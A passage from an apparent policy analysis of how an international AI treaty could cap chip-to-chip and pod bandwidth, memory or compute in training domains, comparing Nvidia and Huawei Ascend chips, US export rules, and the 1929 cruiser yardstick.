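| 64 Nvidia B200s | 1.0 | 1.8 | 70% |
| 208 Ascend 910Cs | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0% |
| 334 Ascend 950DTs | 1.0 | 1.7 | 67% |
| 72 Nvidia B200s | 1.0 | 1.7 | 74% |

When the groups have equal numbers of chips, the cap slows Nvidia's B200s most, because they compute so quickly that communication already takes up more than half of their time. When the groups have equal computing power, the cap brings all three to the same speed, and the 950DTs and B200s lose about the same amount. Systems that overlap communication with computing would lose less.

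With expert parallelism, by contrast, total traffic depends on how many tokens the model processes and how many experts process each token, and barely on the number of chips. If 6.75 times as many chips share the work, each one sends about a seventh as much data, so Huawei keeps nearly all of its advantage. The advantage would help most in training and in processing long prompts, and less in generating text, where delay matters more than bandwidth.

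Which company a cap restricts first depends on its level. A cap between 1.1 and 1.8 TB/s would restrict Nvidia's Rubin but none of the Huawei chips in the table. A cap of 0.95 TB/s would cut Rubin's link speed by almost half. It would also slightly restrict the Ascend 950 as announced, but not the slower version on sale.

A per-chip limit also rewards companies for using more, smaller packages, since each has its own bandwidth allowance, whereas a count cap rewards putting more silicon in each package. Huawei already builds its systems from more, smaller packages.

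### A limit on the whole domain

The adjustable cap that O'Gara and colleagues describe could instead limit the total bandwidth between the chips in a domain. If the limit is W and each chip's link has speed b, a domain can hold W ÷ b chips at full link speed. If each chip has computing power q, the domain's permitted compute is

W × q ÷ b.

A fast link on a weak chip is now a disadvantage, because it uses up more of the allowance for each unit of compute.

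A Blackwell rack has 72 links of 0.9 TB/s, or about 65 TB/s in total. The table shows what the same total would permit with other chips.

| Chip | Chips allowed by 65 TB/s at full link speed | H100-equivalents in the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 162 | 128 |
| Ascend 950, as announced | 65 | 32 |
| Ascend 960, as announced | 59 | 59 |
| Nvidia B300 | 72 | 245 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 36 | 317 |

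Under the bandwidth cap, Nvidia could keep its whole B300 rack, while Huawei could link only 65 Ascend 950s, with about an eighth of the rack's compute. This is slightly stricter than a 72-chip cap for the 950, but much looser for the 910C, which has a slower link. Huawei could link 910Cs with the compute of 128 H100s under the bandwidth cap, compared with 57 under the 72-chip cap. All of Huawei's large systems exceed the bandwidth cap. The CloudMatrix384 has a total bandwidth of 154 TB/s, and the 1,024-chip Atlas 950 now on sale has about 860 TB/s.

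Huawei could keep more chips in the domain by slowing their links. In tensor parallelism this helps only up to a point, because each added chip increases the amount of data to move while the cap on total bandwidth stays fixed. Under the assumptions above, the fastest group would be about 129 Ascend 950DTs with links of 0.5 TB/s. It would take 2.1 milliseconds to process half a layer, about twice as long as 72 B200s. With 334 chips, enough to match the B200s in computing power, the time would rise to 3.2 milliseconds.

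In expert parallelism, a cap on the whole domain's bandwidth would affect Huawei and Nvidia about equally, apart from the delays of a larger group, because their total traffic and total bandwidth are about the same. In tensor parallelism, the same cap would roughly halve Huawei's best speed.

Nvidia would also reach the limit with its next products. Epoch AI reports that the total bandwidth of an Nvidia rack doubles with each generation, from 130 TB/s for Blackwell to 260 for Rubin and 520 for Rubin Ultra, counting both directions. Under a one-way limit of 65 TB/s, a Rubin rack could keep its 72 chips only if their links ran at half speed. It would still have the computing power of 637 H100s, 2.6 times that of the B300 rack. Nvidia could keep raising the computing power of its domains under a fixed bandwidth limit, but the chips would spend more time waiting for data.

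Drafters would also have to decide how to measure bandwidth. The figures above add up the bandwidth of each chip's links. A treaty could instead limit bisection bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between the two halves of a domain, which is about 32 TB/s for a Blackwell rack. Huawei's largest systems use layered networks, which have less bisection bandwidth than their chips' links suggest, so this kind of cap would restrict them less.

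### A limit between pods

The third option restricts only the link between a domain and the outside, as in the pods that Scher and Thiergart propose. To train a model across many pods, an owner would normally use data parallelism, in which each pod holds a full copy of the model and the pods exchange gradients after every batch.

Four quantities determine the bandwidth this requires. P is the number of model parameters, b the number of bytes per gradient value, G the number of tokens per batch, and C the number of useful operations per second that all the pods in the run sustain together.

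1. After each batch, a pod sends b × P bytes of gradients and receives the same amount, so 2 × b × P bytes cross its link.
2. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a batch takes 6 × P × G operations.
3. The pods finish a batch in (6 × P × G) ÷ C seconds.
4. Dividing the data by the time gives the required bandwidth for each pod, counting both directions:

B = (b × C) ÷ (3 × G).

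The bandwidth each pod needs does not depend on the number of parameters. A larger model has more gradients to send, but each batch takes proportionally longer, so the data can move at the same rate. The number of pods and the strength of their chips matter only through total compute, C. Two runs with the same C and batch size need the same bandwidth per pod, even if one uses Ascends and the other B200s.

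Weaker chips need more pods to supply the same compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B run used roughly 16,000 H100s, enough for 128 pods of 128 chips. The same total compute would take about 56 pods of 128 B200s or 260 pods of 128 Ascend 950DTs. Each pod would need 131 GB/s in each direction, for a total of about 7 TB/s across the B200 pods and 34 TB/s across the Ascend pods. A limit on each pod would affect the two runs equally, while a limit on the total traffic in a data centre would restrict the Ascends first. Inspectors would also have to monitor more than four times as many links for the Chinese run.

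If a treaty limits each pod to L bytes per second in each direction, the fastest possible run is

C = (6 × G × L) ÷ b.

Every state would face the same cap, so a high cap would first affect the state that could run the largest clusters, currently the United States. But the cap would have to be far below current practice to have any effect. Nvidia's scale-out network carries about 100 GB/s per chip, or 7.2 TB/s for a 72-chip rack. That rack total is 55 times what each pod would have needed for the Llama run.

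The formula assumes that the pods exchange gradients after every batch and can compute while the data travel. Doubling the batch size halves the bandwidth needed, though very large batches eventually make training less efficient. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the parameters but the pods still exchange gradients for all of them, so the required bandwidth is higher by the ratio of total to active parameters.

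The formula also assumes that a whole copy of the model fits in one pod, which is harder with chips that have less memory. If training takes 16 bytes per parameter and 80% of the memory is usable, a pod of 128 Ascend 950DTs with 96 gigabytes each can hold about 610 billion parameters, and a pod of 128 B300s can hold about 1.8 trillion. For models between those sizes, a Chinese developer would have to split each copy across pods, while an American developer would not.

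### Scher and Thiergart's example limits

Scher and Thiergart chose pods of 128 H100s because Meta used that many to hold each copy of Llama 3.1 405B. The model's gradients take up about 810 GB at two bytes per value, and each batch took about 6.2 seconds, so a pod would have to send and receive 131 GB/s.

The general formula gives nearly the same answer from different inputs. If 128 such pods sustain 40% of their peak, C is 6.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. Each batch had about 16.8 million tokens, so B is 257 GB/s in both directions combined, or 129 GB/s each way.

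Serving users takes far less bandwidth than training. Scher and Thiergart base their estimate on a test in which 16 H100s processed about 5,000 tokens of user input per second. At that rate, 128 chips would process about 40,000 tokens per second, which at 17 bits per token is 85 kilobytes per second. Training needs about 1.5 million times as much.

Training methods that communicate less weaken any such limit, so Scher and Thiergart allow for a 10,000-fold reduction in traffic, which lowers the requirement for training to about 13 megabytes per second (MB/s). They suggest a limit of one megabit per second (125 KB/s) in each direction, slightly more than they estimate inference needs. This limit would make even the low-traffic training run about 100 times slower. They describe the figure as an illustration and expect any real limit to need revision as training methods change.

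With that allowance, the fastest run across linked pods would sustain about 6.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second and take about six months to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the level above which the MIRI draft treaty would ban training. This speed limit is the same for both countries, but it doesn't apply to a run within a single pod. At 40% of peak, a pod of 128 B200s would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a little over three months, while a pod of 128 Ascend 950DTs would take about 15 months.

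An owner of B200 pods would gain nothing by linking them under this limit, since one pod is already faster than the ceiling. Linking Ascend pods could make them faster, but they would still be slower than a single B200 pod. The limit on outside bandwidth is fair in itself, but defining a pod as a number of chips favors stronger chips, which is the same problem the count cap has.

Pods that used pipeline parallelism would exchange activations instead of gradients. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a 125 KB/s link could carry activations for only 12.5 tokens per second, assuming 5,000 two-byte values per token, while the Llama run processed about 2.6 million tokens per second. Here too, the traffic at each boundary depends on the speed of the run and the design of the model, not on the chips. But activations need much less bandwidth than gradients in ordinary training, which leaves a smaller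 gap between permitted inference and prohibited training.

The limit would also slow permitted work. Loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod at 125 KB/s would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that occasionally allows full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors would need a way to confirm what the owner moved during those periods. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose loading models through a server that the inspectors trust.

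### What the prototype measured

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the difference between training and inference traffic in a project that Scher supervised. They used two servers with two Nvidia A100s each, joined by a 12.5 GB/s Ethernet link. They trained two language models across the servers, one dense and one mixture-of-experts, and separately ran models that generated text, images and video.

| Work | Traffic between servers |
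|---|---|
| Training | About 1 to 3 GB/s, averaged over time |
| Generating text | About 10 KB/s |
| Generating images, one every two seconds | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Generating short videos | Less than images, with longer gaps between bursts |

One proposal is a hard limit of 1 MB/s, eight times the figure Scher and Thiergart suggested. All the inference work stayed below 1 MB/s once the model had loaded, and training used at least a thousand times that much bandwidth.

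The prototype supports the basic idea but is only a loose check on the formula, because its software sent model parameters between the servers as well as gradients, and the formula leaves out that extra traffic. Four A100s at 40% of peak would need about 2.5 GB/s each way if each batch had about 67,000 tokens, a plausible size for such a small cluster. The Llama run had about 13,000 times as much compute but also a batch 250 times as large, so it needed only about 50 times as much bandwidth.

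In the image test, generating one image every two seconds produced peaks at 70% of the proposed 1 MB/s limit. A rack of 72 modern chips could generate images many times faster and would probably exceed the limit. Scher and Thiergart anticipated this and suggested restricting most pods to text and more closely overseeing those that produce other media.

A fast rack could exceed the limit even when generating only text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that current hardware generates up to about 10,000 tokens per second per chip with DeepSeek-R1. At two bytes per token, a 72-chip rack would need 1.4 MB/s. The CloudMatrix384 generates 1,943 tokens per second per chip with the same model, so 72 of its Ascend 910Cs would need only 0.28 MB/s. For pods with equal numbers of chips, a fixed limit would therefore restrict inference on Nvidia's systems before Huawei's. Better compression could reduce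 both figures, and the limit could rise several times over and still be far below what ordinary training needs.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that production systems are larger and combine several kinds of parallelism. They also leave open whether a limit would stop reinforcement learning, in which a model generates a lot of text and learns from the results. Much of that work is inference, which the limit is designed to permit.

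### The American limit of 2022

The United States has already tried limiting chip-to-chip bandwidth through export controls. The Commerce Department rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) required a licence to sell a chip to China if the chip reached 4,800 on a performance measure similar to TPP and could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, counting both directions and excluding ordinary memory. A chip below either threshold was not covered by this control.

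The rule covered chips that had such a link speed or could be programmed to have it. A manufacturer therefore could not comply by slowing the link in software that a customer might change. The Bureau of Industry and Security also used the highest speed in the manufacturer's manual or brochure as the chip's official speed, so officials did not need to test each product.

Nvidia could stay within the rule without reducing computing performance. The H100 has a TPP of 15,824, more than three times the threshold, and its links carry 900 GB/s in both directions combined. For the Chinese market, Nvidia made the H800, which kept the H100's performance in the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic that AI typically uses but cut link bandwidth to 400 GB/s.

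Cutting the link's bandwidth by 56% probably reduced performance by a much smaller percentage. In the simple model used above, eight H100s sharing Llama's layers take 9.4 milliseconds for half a layer, and eight H800s take 10.7, or 14% longer. The difference is small because chips in a group of eight spend most of their time computing. The same cut would slow a larger group more.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which showed that a limit on each chip's link does not prevent a large training run if buyers can still get many chips with full computing performance. DeepSeek's loss from the slower links is unknown because there was no matching run on H100s. Skilled engineering helped DeepSeek, so another developer might have lost more.

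The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the two-part test. A chip now needed a licence if its TPP reached 4,800, whatever its link speed. The H800's TPP was well over that limit. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also needed a licence if its performance density (TPP divided by die area) was 5.92 or more. According to the rule, some chips outside the 2022 controls could provide nearly the same capability for training AI models.

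The 2023 rule is unclear about whether it keeps the transfer-rate parameter. In a reply to a public comment, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it was retaining the parameter, but the new thresholds omit it. The law firm Baker McKenzie also read the rule as dropping the interconnect bandwidth parameter.

The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match a restricted one, which is the strategy Huawei now follows. A US official quoted by the trade publication Export Compliance Daily described the practice as stringing chips together.

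Link speed became a licensing criterion again in April 2025. NVIDIA disclosed that the US government now required a licence for the H20, a chip with reduced computing performance made for the Chinese market, and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Fortune (2025) reported that in late July the government signalled that it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce.

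Huawei's own chips now exceed both thresholds of the 2022 rule. The Ascend 910C has a TPP of 12,480 and a link speed of about 800 GB/s, counting both directions. If the two countries adopted 600 GB/s as a common limit, the 910C would lose a quarter of its link speed and the Ascend 950, as announced, would lose 70%. Nvidia's B300 would lose two thirds and its Rubin 83%.

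## Units that adjust for chip quality

A normalized cap rates each type of chip and limits the total rating for the domain, so weak chips use up less of the allowance than strong ones. The ratings determine how many Chinese chips count as much as one American chip. One Nvidia B300 counts as much as 6.75 Ascend 950DTs if the ratings are based on peak 4-bit computing performance, but only two if they are based on memory.

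The table shows what happens if a treaty caps a given quantity in each domain at the total for 16 Nvidia H100s. The number 16 is the monitoring threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, but here it is a hard cap.

| Quantity limited | Level | 950DTs allowed | B300s allowed | Compute, China / US (H100-equivalents) | Memory, China / US (TB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing performance | 253,440 TPP | 31 | 4 | 15.7 / 13.6 | 4.5 / 1.2 |
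| Memory capacity | 1,280 GB | 8 | 4 | 4.0 / 13.6 | 1.2 / 1.2 |
| Memory bandwidth | 53.6 TB/s | 13 | 6 | 6.6 / 20.5 | 1.9 / 1.7 |

### Computing performance

Scher and colleagues add up the TPP of every chip in a cluster. They rate the H100 at 15,840, so 16 H100s total 253,440. A B300 performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 13,500 × 4, or 54,000. The Ascend 950DT performs 2,000 trillion, so its TPP is 8,000. Under a cap of 253,440, a domain could hold four B300s or 31 Ascends.

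This unit removes the count cap's bias against weak chips, but it overcorrects. The Chinese group has slightly more computing performance than the American one and almost four times as much memory, because an Ascend has about a seventh of a B300's arithmetic speed but half its memory. If training takes 16 bytes per parameter and 80% of the memory is usable, the Ascends could train a model of about 220 billion parameters within the domain, compared with about 58 billion for the B300s. Kimi K3, which takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, would fit on the Ascends but not on the B300s.

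The imbalance is smaller for the Ascends that Huawei now sells, which are slower and have less memory than the announced version. The same cap would allow about 35 of them, with 3.4 terabytes of memory in total, 2.9 times as much as the American group.

When the cap is low, rounding down to whole chips adds to the imbalance. Four B300s use only 85% of the allowance, but a fifth would exceed it. Nvidia's Rubin counts as 8.8 H100-equivalents, so a domain could hold only one, leaving 45% of the allowance unused. If the cap were ten times as high, rounding would hardly matter, because a domain could hold 46 B300s or 316 Ascends, and either group would use at least 98% of the allowance.

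Inspectors would need to count the chips, identify the model and apply an agreed speed for it. Identifying the model takes some care because versions of the Ascend 950 differ in how many cores are switched on. Inspectors would also need to know which chips to count together. Scher and colleagues treat chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to share work. That definition suits a monitoring threshold, but a cap on scale-up domains would need a narrower one, because two separate domains in the same building would otherwise count as one.

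In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that used summed TPP to cap how many advanced chips most countries could import. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) gives the basic allowance as 790 million TPP per country between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Officials could add up shipments of different chips without deciding how many of one chip equalled another. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before the limits took effect, so nobody learned how well they would have worked. The rule also limited national totals, which are easier to define than the contents of a domain.

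### Memory capacity and memory bandwidth

A memory limit caps the total gigabytes attached to the chips. A limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, would allow eight Ascend 950DTs or four B300s. Both groups could hold the same model, but the American one would have 3.4 times the computing performance. A memory limit therefore favours the United States, though less than a count cap, under which the American group would have 6.75 times the performance.

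The American advantage would grow as Nvidia's chips gain computing performance faster than memory. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia is considering versions of Rubin Ultra with as little as 192 gigabytes because memory is scarce. Six of those would fit under the limit and together provide about 58 H100-equivalents. A memory limit would give Nvidia another reason to choose that design.

Memory capacity is fairly easy to check, since it comes in whole stacks and manufacturers state it for each model. Deciding which memory to count is harder. The Ascend 950PR probably uses a cheaper type than HBM, in which case a treaty that counted only HBM would leave out the chip's 128 gigabytes. Servers also have ordinary memory that the AI chips can use, though more slowly, so counting all the memory in a server would penalise owners for equipment that does little for AI.

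A limit on memory bandwidth partly solves this, because chips with slow memory use up little of the allowance. An H100 reads its memory at 3.35 TB/s, so a cap equal to 16 H100s would be 53.6 TB/s. That cap would allow 13 Ascend 950DTs or six B300s, and the two groups could generate text at about the same speed when memory bandwidth is the bottleneck. The six B300s would still have three times the computing performance, so this unit favours the United States in training and in processing long prompts.

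The number of Ascend 950 chips that Huawei could link would depend on the unit and the version of the chip. The 950PR and 950DT use the same computing dies, so a compute limit would allow 31 of either. A bandwidth limit would allow 33 of the 950PR, which has 1.6 TB/s, but only 13 of the 950DT. Under that limit, Huawei could link more computing performance by using the 950PR, which has slower memory. Inspectors would have to distinguish the versions, and might need to test them, since bandwidth depends on memory speed as well as the number of stacks.

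The unit also affects the cost of filling the allowance. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit computing performance per dollar as the Ascend 950DT, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Filling the compute allowance would cost about $620,000 with Ascends and $160,000 with B300s, so Chinese owners would pay almost four times as much to use a limit that may look generous to China. Filling the bandwidth allowance would cost $260,000 with Ascends and $240,000 with B300s.

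### How number formats move the exchange rate

The MIRI draft defines an H100-equivalent in two ways, as 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second or as a TPP of 15,840. The two definitions match for the H100, which runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 and so has the same TPP in both formats. They differ for newer chips that have gained most of their speed at 4 bits. The next table applies the cap of 16 H100-equivalents under three rules, using the B200's 16-bit speed for the B300.

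| Rule for rating chips | 950DTs equal to one B300 | 950DTs allowed | B300s allowed | Memory, China / US (TB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 4.6 | 32 | 7 | 4.6 / 2.0 |
| TPP at 4 bits | 6.75 | 31 | 4 | 4.5 / 1.2 |
| 4-bit operations per second, compared with the H100's 8-bit speed | 6.75 | 15 | 2 | 2.2 / 0.6 |

Rating chips by their 4-bit TPP instead of their 16-bit speed would cut the number of permitted B300s from seven to four, but the number of permitted Ascends only from 32 to 31. American negotiators would therefore prefer the 16-bit rule. The third rule counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. It keeps the 4-bit exchange rate but roughly halves both countries' domains, because the H100 has no 4-bit mode and has to be rated at its 8-bit speed.

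The rate at 8 bits depends on the B300's speed at that precision. If the B300 runs half as fast at 8 bits as at 4, one equals 6.75 Ascends. If its 8-bit speed is only twice the B200's 16-bit speed, one equals 4.5 Ascends, and seven B300s would comply. Both sides would have to settle such details for each new chip.

Some older chips, such as the Ascend 910C, have no native 8-bit floating-point mode. If a treaty rates the 910C at 16 bits, 20 of them fit under the cap. A treaty that counted only how fast each chip could run an 8-bit model might instead divide the 910C's 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed. The 910C's rating would then be 0.39, and 40 would fit.

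The draft also counts training runs differently from chips. Scher and colleagues count the operations in a run either as 16-bit equivalents or in the format used, whichever is higher. A 4-bit operation therefore counts in full towards the ban on runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, but TPP gives it only a quarter of the weight of a 16-bit one. A cluster with a TPP of 253,440 at every precision could reach the limit four times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, if developers could train at 4 bits and keep the chips equally busy. Using the same counting rule for chips and runs would remove this mismatch.

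### Peak speed and measured speed

All of these ratings use the manufacturer's peak figures, which chips never sustain. Huawei's Pangu team reached 30% of peak in its large training run. If American developers sustain 40%, as Xu and colleagues assume for training, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents of peak performance would leave a Chinese group with 4.8 H100-equivalents of useful performance and an American group with 6.4, a third more. Epoch AI also expects the practical gap to be wider than specifications suggest, because Nvidia's software is more mature. It says its H100-equivalent leaves out memory, domain size and the type of work, among other factors.

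A cap on measured performance would account for these factors. Negotiators would choose a set of tasks, such as training a certain model or generating text with it at a minimum speed per user. They would run the tasks on each type of domain and cap the result. Testing a whole domain would also capture the quality of its network, so negotiators would not need to decide how to compare Huawei's layered design with Nvidia's non-blocking one.

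The choice of tasks would still set the exchange rate. Without a matched test of the two chips, their specifications give a rough range. When memory bandwidth is the bottleneck, two Ascend 950DTs do the work of one B300. When 4-bit computing is the bottleneck, it takes 6.75. For a mixture, if s is the share of its time that a B300 spends on memory-limited work, the exchange rate is

R = 2 × s + 6.75 × (1 − s).

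R is about 2.5 if a B300 spends 90% of its time on memory-limited work, 4.4 if it spends half, and 6.3 if it spends 10%. China would want tests made up mostly of long prompts and heavy arithmetic, while the United States would want mostly text generation.

Software creates a bigger problem, because it affects the score and a state under a cap benefits from a low one. Epoch AI compares two serving programs on the same Nvidia rack, and one produces almost five times as much output as the other. If the United States submitted the slower program's result, the rack would be rated at about a fifth of what it can do. Inspectors could let each side tune the other's machines and record the higher score, but that would give a rival's engineers close access to hardware and software that both governments want to protect.

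Rating chips by measured performance would favour China for now, because its less mature software would lower its chips' scores and let it link more of them under a cap. China would gain again if its software improved before the next test, since its chips would then outperform their ratings. Peak ratings overstate what Huawei's Ascend chips deliver, but they are a more practical basis for a cap because they are harder to manipulate and easier to verify.

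### Limiting compute and memory together

A treaty could reduce the overcorrection by applying two limits at once. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends that registration thresholds for clusters cover memory as well as compute. Scher and colleagues argue that memory matters less than operations per second in training, but one version of the MIRI draft also includes the 1,280-gigabyte memory test described earlier.

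The case for a second limit is strongest for inference. The 31 Ascends allowed by a compute limit could together read their memory at 124 TB/s, and the four B300s at 32 TB/s. When reading DeepSeek-R1's parameters is the bottleneck, the Ascends would need at least 5.4 milliseconds per token and the B300s at least 21. A government worried about fast, large-scale use of a dangerous model would not regard the two domains as equal.

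American export policy ran into the same problem. As Goujon and colleagues point out, Nvidia's H20 did not count towards the 2025 country limits because its computing performance was below the threshold. The limits considered only compute, so they left out a chip that was valuable for generating text. Within three months the government introduced the separate licence requirement for the H20.

With two limits, a domain may hold only as many chips as the stricter one allows. If C is the compute limit, M is the memory limit, and each chip has computing performance q and memory m, the permitted number is

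n = the smaller of C ÷ q and M ÷ m, rounded down.

The next table keeps the compute limit at 16 H100-equivalents and varies the memory limit.

| Memory limit | 950DTs allowed | B300s allowed | Compute, China / US (H100-equivalents) | Memory, China / US (TB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 4 | 15.7 / 13.6 | 4.5 / 1.2 |
| 2,500 GB | 17 | 4 | 8.6 / 13.6 | 2.4 / 1.2 |
| 1,280 GB | 8 | 4 | 4.0 / 13.6 | 1.2 / 1.2 |

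A limit of 1,280 gigabytes removes China's advantage in memory but leaves it with less than a third of the American group's computing performance. This happens because the memory and compute limits are set in the same ratio as an H100's memory and compute. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory per H100-equivalent and a B300 has 84, but an Ascend 950DT has 285. Nvidia's chips therefore reach both limits at almost the same point, while Huawei's reach the memory limit long before the compute limit.

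Before rounding to whole chips, any memory limit between about 1,350 and 4,560 gigabytes restricts the Ascends but not the B300s. Within that range, the limit determines how the advantage is divided. At about 2,500 gigabytes, the United States leads in compute and China leads in memory, each by a factor of 1.8. With whole chips, the American lead is 1.6 and the Chinese lead is 2.1. The two countries are still not equal in both compute and memory, but neither has the fourfold advantage that one of them has under a single limit.

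### A weighted formula

Instead of two limits, negotiators could combine several properties into one score. If c, m and b are a chip's computing performance, memory capacity and memory bandwidth as multiples of an H100's, the score of a domain of n chips is

S = n × (w<sub>c</sub> × c + w<sub>m</sub> × m + w<sub>b</sub> × b).

The weights w<sub>c</sub>, w<sub>m</sub> and w<sub>b</sub> add up to 1. The Ascend 950DT has c = 0.51, m = 1.8 and b = 1.19. The B300 has c = 3.41, m = 3.6 and b = 2.39.

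Weights of 0.8 for compute and 0.1 each for memory capacity and bandwidth might suit a treaty aimed at training. For a treaty aimed at text generation, 0.2 for compute and 0.4 each for memory capacity and bandwidth might suit better. The last column shows how many Ascend chips would score the same as an Nvidia rack of 72 B300s.

| Weights (compute / capacity / bandwidth) | Score of one 950DT | Score of one B300 | 950DTs equal to one B300 | 950DTs equal to 72 B300s |
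|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 4.7 | 340 |
| 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.4 | 1.30 | 3.08 | 2.4 | 170 |

Changing the weights halves the number of Ascends that Huawei could link but does not affect the Nvidia rack. Engineers can narrow the choice of weights if the parties agree on what they want to prevent, but they cannot determine how much the parties should worry about training compared with inference. The parties would have to bargain over that, and each could work out in advance which weights favoured its own chips.

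An additive score also depends on which chip is the reference. With the first set of weights, one B300 equals 4.7 Ascends if the H100 is the reference, 4.6 if the B300 is, and 5.8 if the Ascend is. Multiplying the three ratios, each raised to the power of its weight, gives the same result for every reference chip. That result is 5.3 with the first set of weights and 2.6 with the second, so the choice of weights still matters far more than the choice between adding and multiplying.

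To calculate a combined score, inspectors would need all the data that the separate limits require, plus agreement on the weights. A score also allows trade-offs that separate limits prevent. For example, an owner could remove memory and add computing performance without changing the total. That change might help the activity the treaty was meant to restrict.

### The cruiser yardstick of 1929

Britain and the United States once tried to settle a similar dispute with a formula. The US Navy wanted large cruisers of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. Britain had bases around the world and long shipping routes to patrol, so it needed more ships and wanted many of them to be smaller, with 6-inch guns. A conference in Geneva broke down over this in 1927 (Braisted 1991, *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*). Britain's claim for 70 to 75 cruisers came to about 600,000 tons, twice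 what the US Navy's advisory board had recommended for each country.

In February 1929 Admiral Hilary Jones suggested a formula for expressing the value of a 6-inch cruiser in terms of an 8-inch one. The American ambassador Hugh Gibson presented the idea, soon known as the yardstick, to a League of Nations disarmament commission that April. The commission adjourned without debating it, and Time reported that neither Britain nor Japan had asked to see the details. But the American and British governments took it up in direct talks that summer. The British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, wrote in a message preserved by the US State Department that "we can do little now without the yardstick".

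In late July, Secretary of State Henry Stimson set out the American version in a telegram, which the US State Department published as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)*. The standard unit would be a new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns. Negotiators would compare other cruisers with it by displacement, age and guns, ignoring protection and speed because these depended on the other three. Stimson thought they would then only have to settle the discounts for age and gun size.

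In effect, a ship's rated tonnage would be

rated tonnage = displacement × age factor × gun factor.

Jones put the gun factor for a 6-inch cruiser at 0.96. Its guns were smaller but fired faster, and they were just as effective at normal battle ranges. He thought a cruiser kept 60% of its value at the end of its 20-year life, while the navy's General Board, an advisory body he had served on, said 50%. A new 7,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns would rate 6,720 tons. After 20 years, it would rate 4,032 tons with Jones's age factor or 3,360 with the Board's.

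The US Navy's own experts thus disagreed about the inputs before they had to persuade the British. Braisted reports that the Board considered the age and gun factors subjective and preferred to limit plain tonnage in each category of ship. The Americans also kept their values for the formula secret from the British during the talks, so it could not settle disputes between them. Stimson later recalled that Jones had once dismissed the yardstick as camouflage.

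By September the two sides had nearly agreed on total tonnage but still disagreed about three cruisers. The United States wanted 21 cruisers with 8-inch guns, and Britain would accept 18. In a second telegram to Dawes, the US State Department wrote that the other three could be 10,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns, the same ships with 6-inch guns, or replaced by about four smaller cruisers. The yardstick was supposed to answer this kind of question but did not.

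The London Naval Treaty of 1930 divided cruisers into two classes by gun size and gave each country a tonnage limit for each class, but it contained no general formula.

| Limit | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches, number | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches, tons | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Cruisers with smaller guns, tons | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
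| All cruisers, tons | 323,500 | 339,000 | 208,850 |

The treaty did include one exchange rate. The United States could give up any of its last three 8-inch cruisers, of 10,000 tons each, and build 15,166 tons of 6-inch cruisers for each one it gave up. That valued a ton of 6-inch cruiser at 0.66 of a ton of 8-inch cruiser, far below Jones's 0.96.

The unusual figure probably came from the totals. If the United States exchanged all three ships, it would have 150,000 tons of 8-inch cruisers and 188,998 tons of 6-inch cruisers. The total, 338,998 tons, would be almost exactly Britain's 339,000. The negotiators seem to have agreed on the fleets first and then chosen a rate that produced them.

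An AI treaty could copy this approach by listing how many chips of each class a domain may hold and setting a fixed exchange rate between classes. It might allow 72 chips rated between 2 and 4 H100-equivalents, or 340 rated below 1. The parties would still have to bargain over the numbers, but they would not need to agree on a reason for them. They would need to add classes as chips improved, and companies would design chips to fall just under each boundary.

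The 1922 Washington naval treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and navies built up to both limits. At the London conference, an American naval constructor, Captain A. H. Van Keuren, called the resulting ship "an artificial type" because it sacrificed protection for speed and gun size. Chip companies would similarly have an incentive to add memory if a treaty counted only computing performance, and to leave it out if the treaty counted only memory.

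### Choosing a unit for each purpose

If the aim is to keep an isolated domain from completing a banned training run, a cap measured in computing performance distorts least. The rating should use the number format in which developers train. At 16 bits, a cap of 16 H100-equivalents would allow 32 Ascend 950DTs or seven B300s. Running at 40% of peak performance, either group would need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If Huawei's software sustained only 30%, the Ascend group would need almost seven years, so the remaining bias would be against China. The Ascend group's extra memory would let it hold a larger model but would not let it perform operations faster.

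Memory capacity is the better unit if the aim is to limit the size of the model that a domain can hold. A 1,280-gigabyte limit would allow eight Ascends or four B300s, which have exactly the same total memory. The American chips would run the same model faster whenever arithmetic was the bottleneck, but this matters less if the treaty is meant to control which models can run at all.

If the aim is to limit how fast a domain can generate text, a cap on memory bandwidth would come closest to treating the two chips equally. Thirteen Ascends would need at least 13 milliseconds to read DeepSeek-R1's parameters, and six B300s would need at least 14. Software and network delays would widen the difference. Tests on an agreed model would therefore be a useful check, if both sides accepted the access that testing requires.

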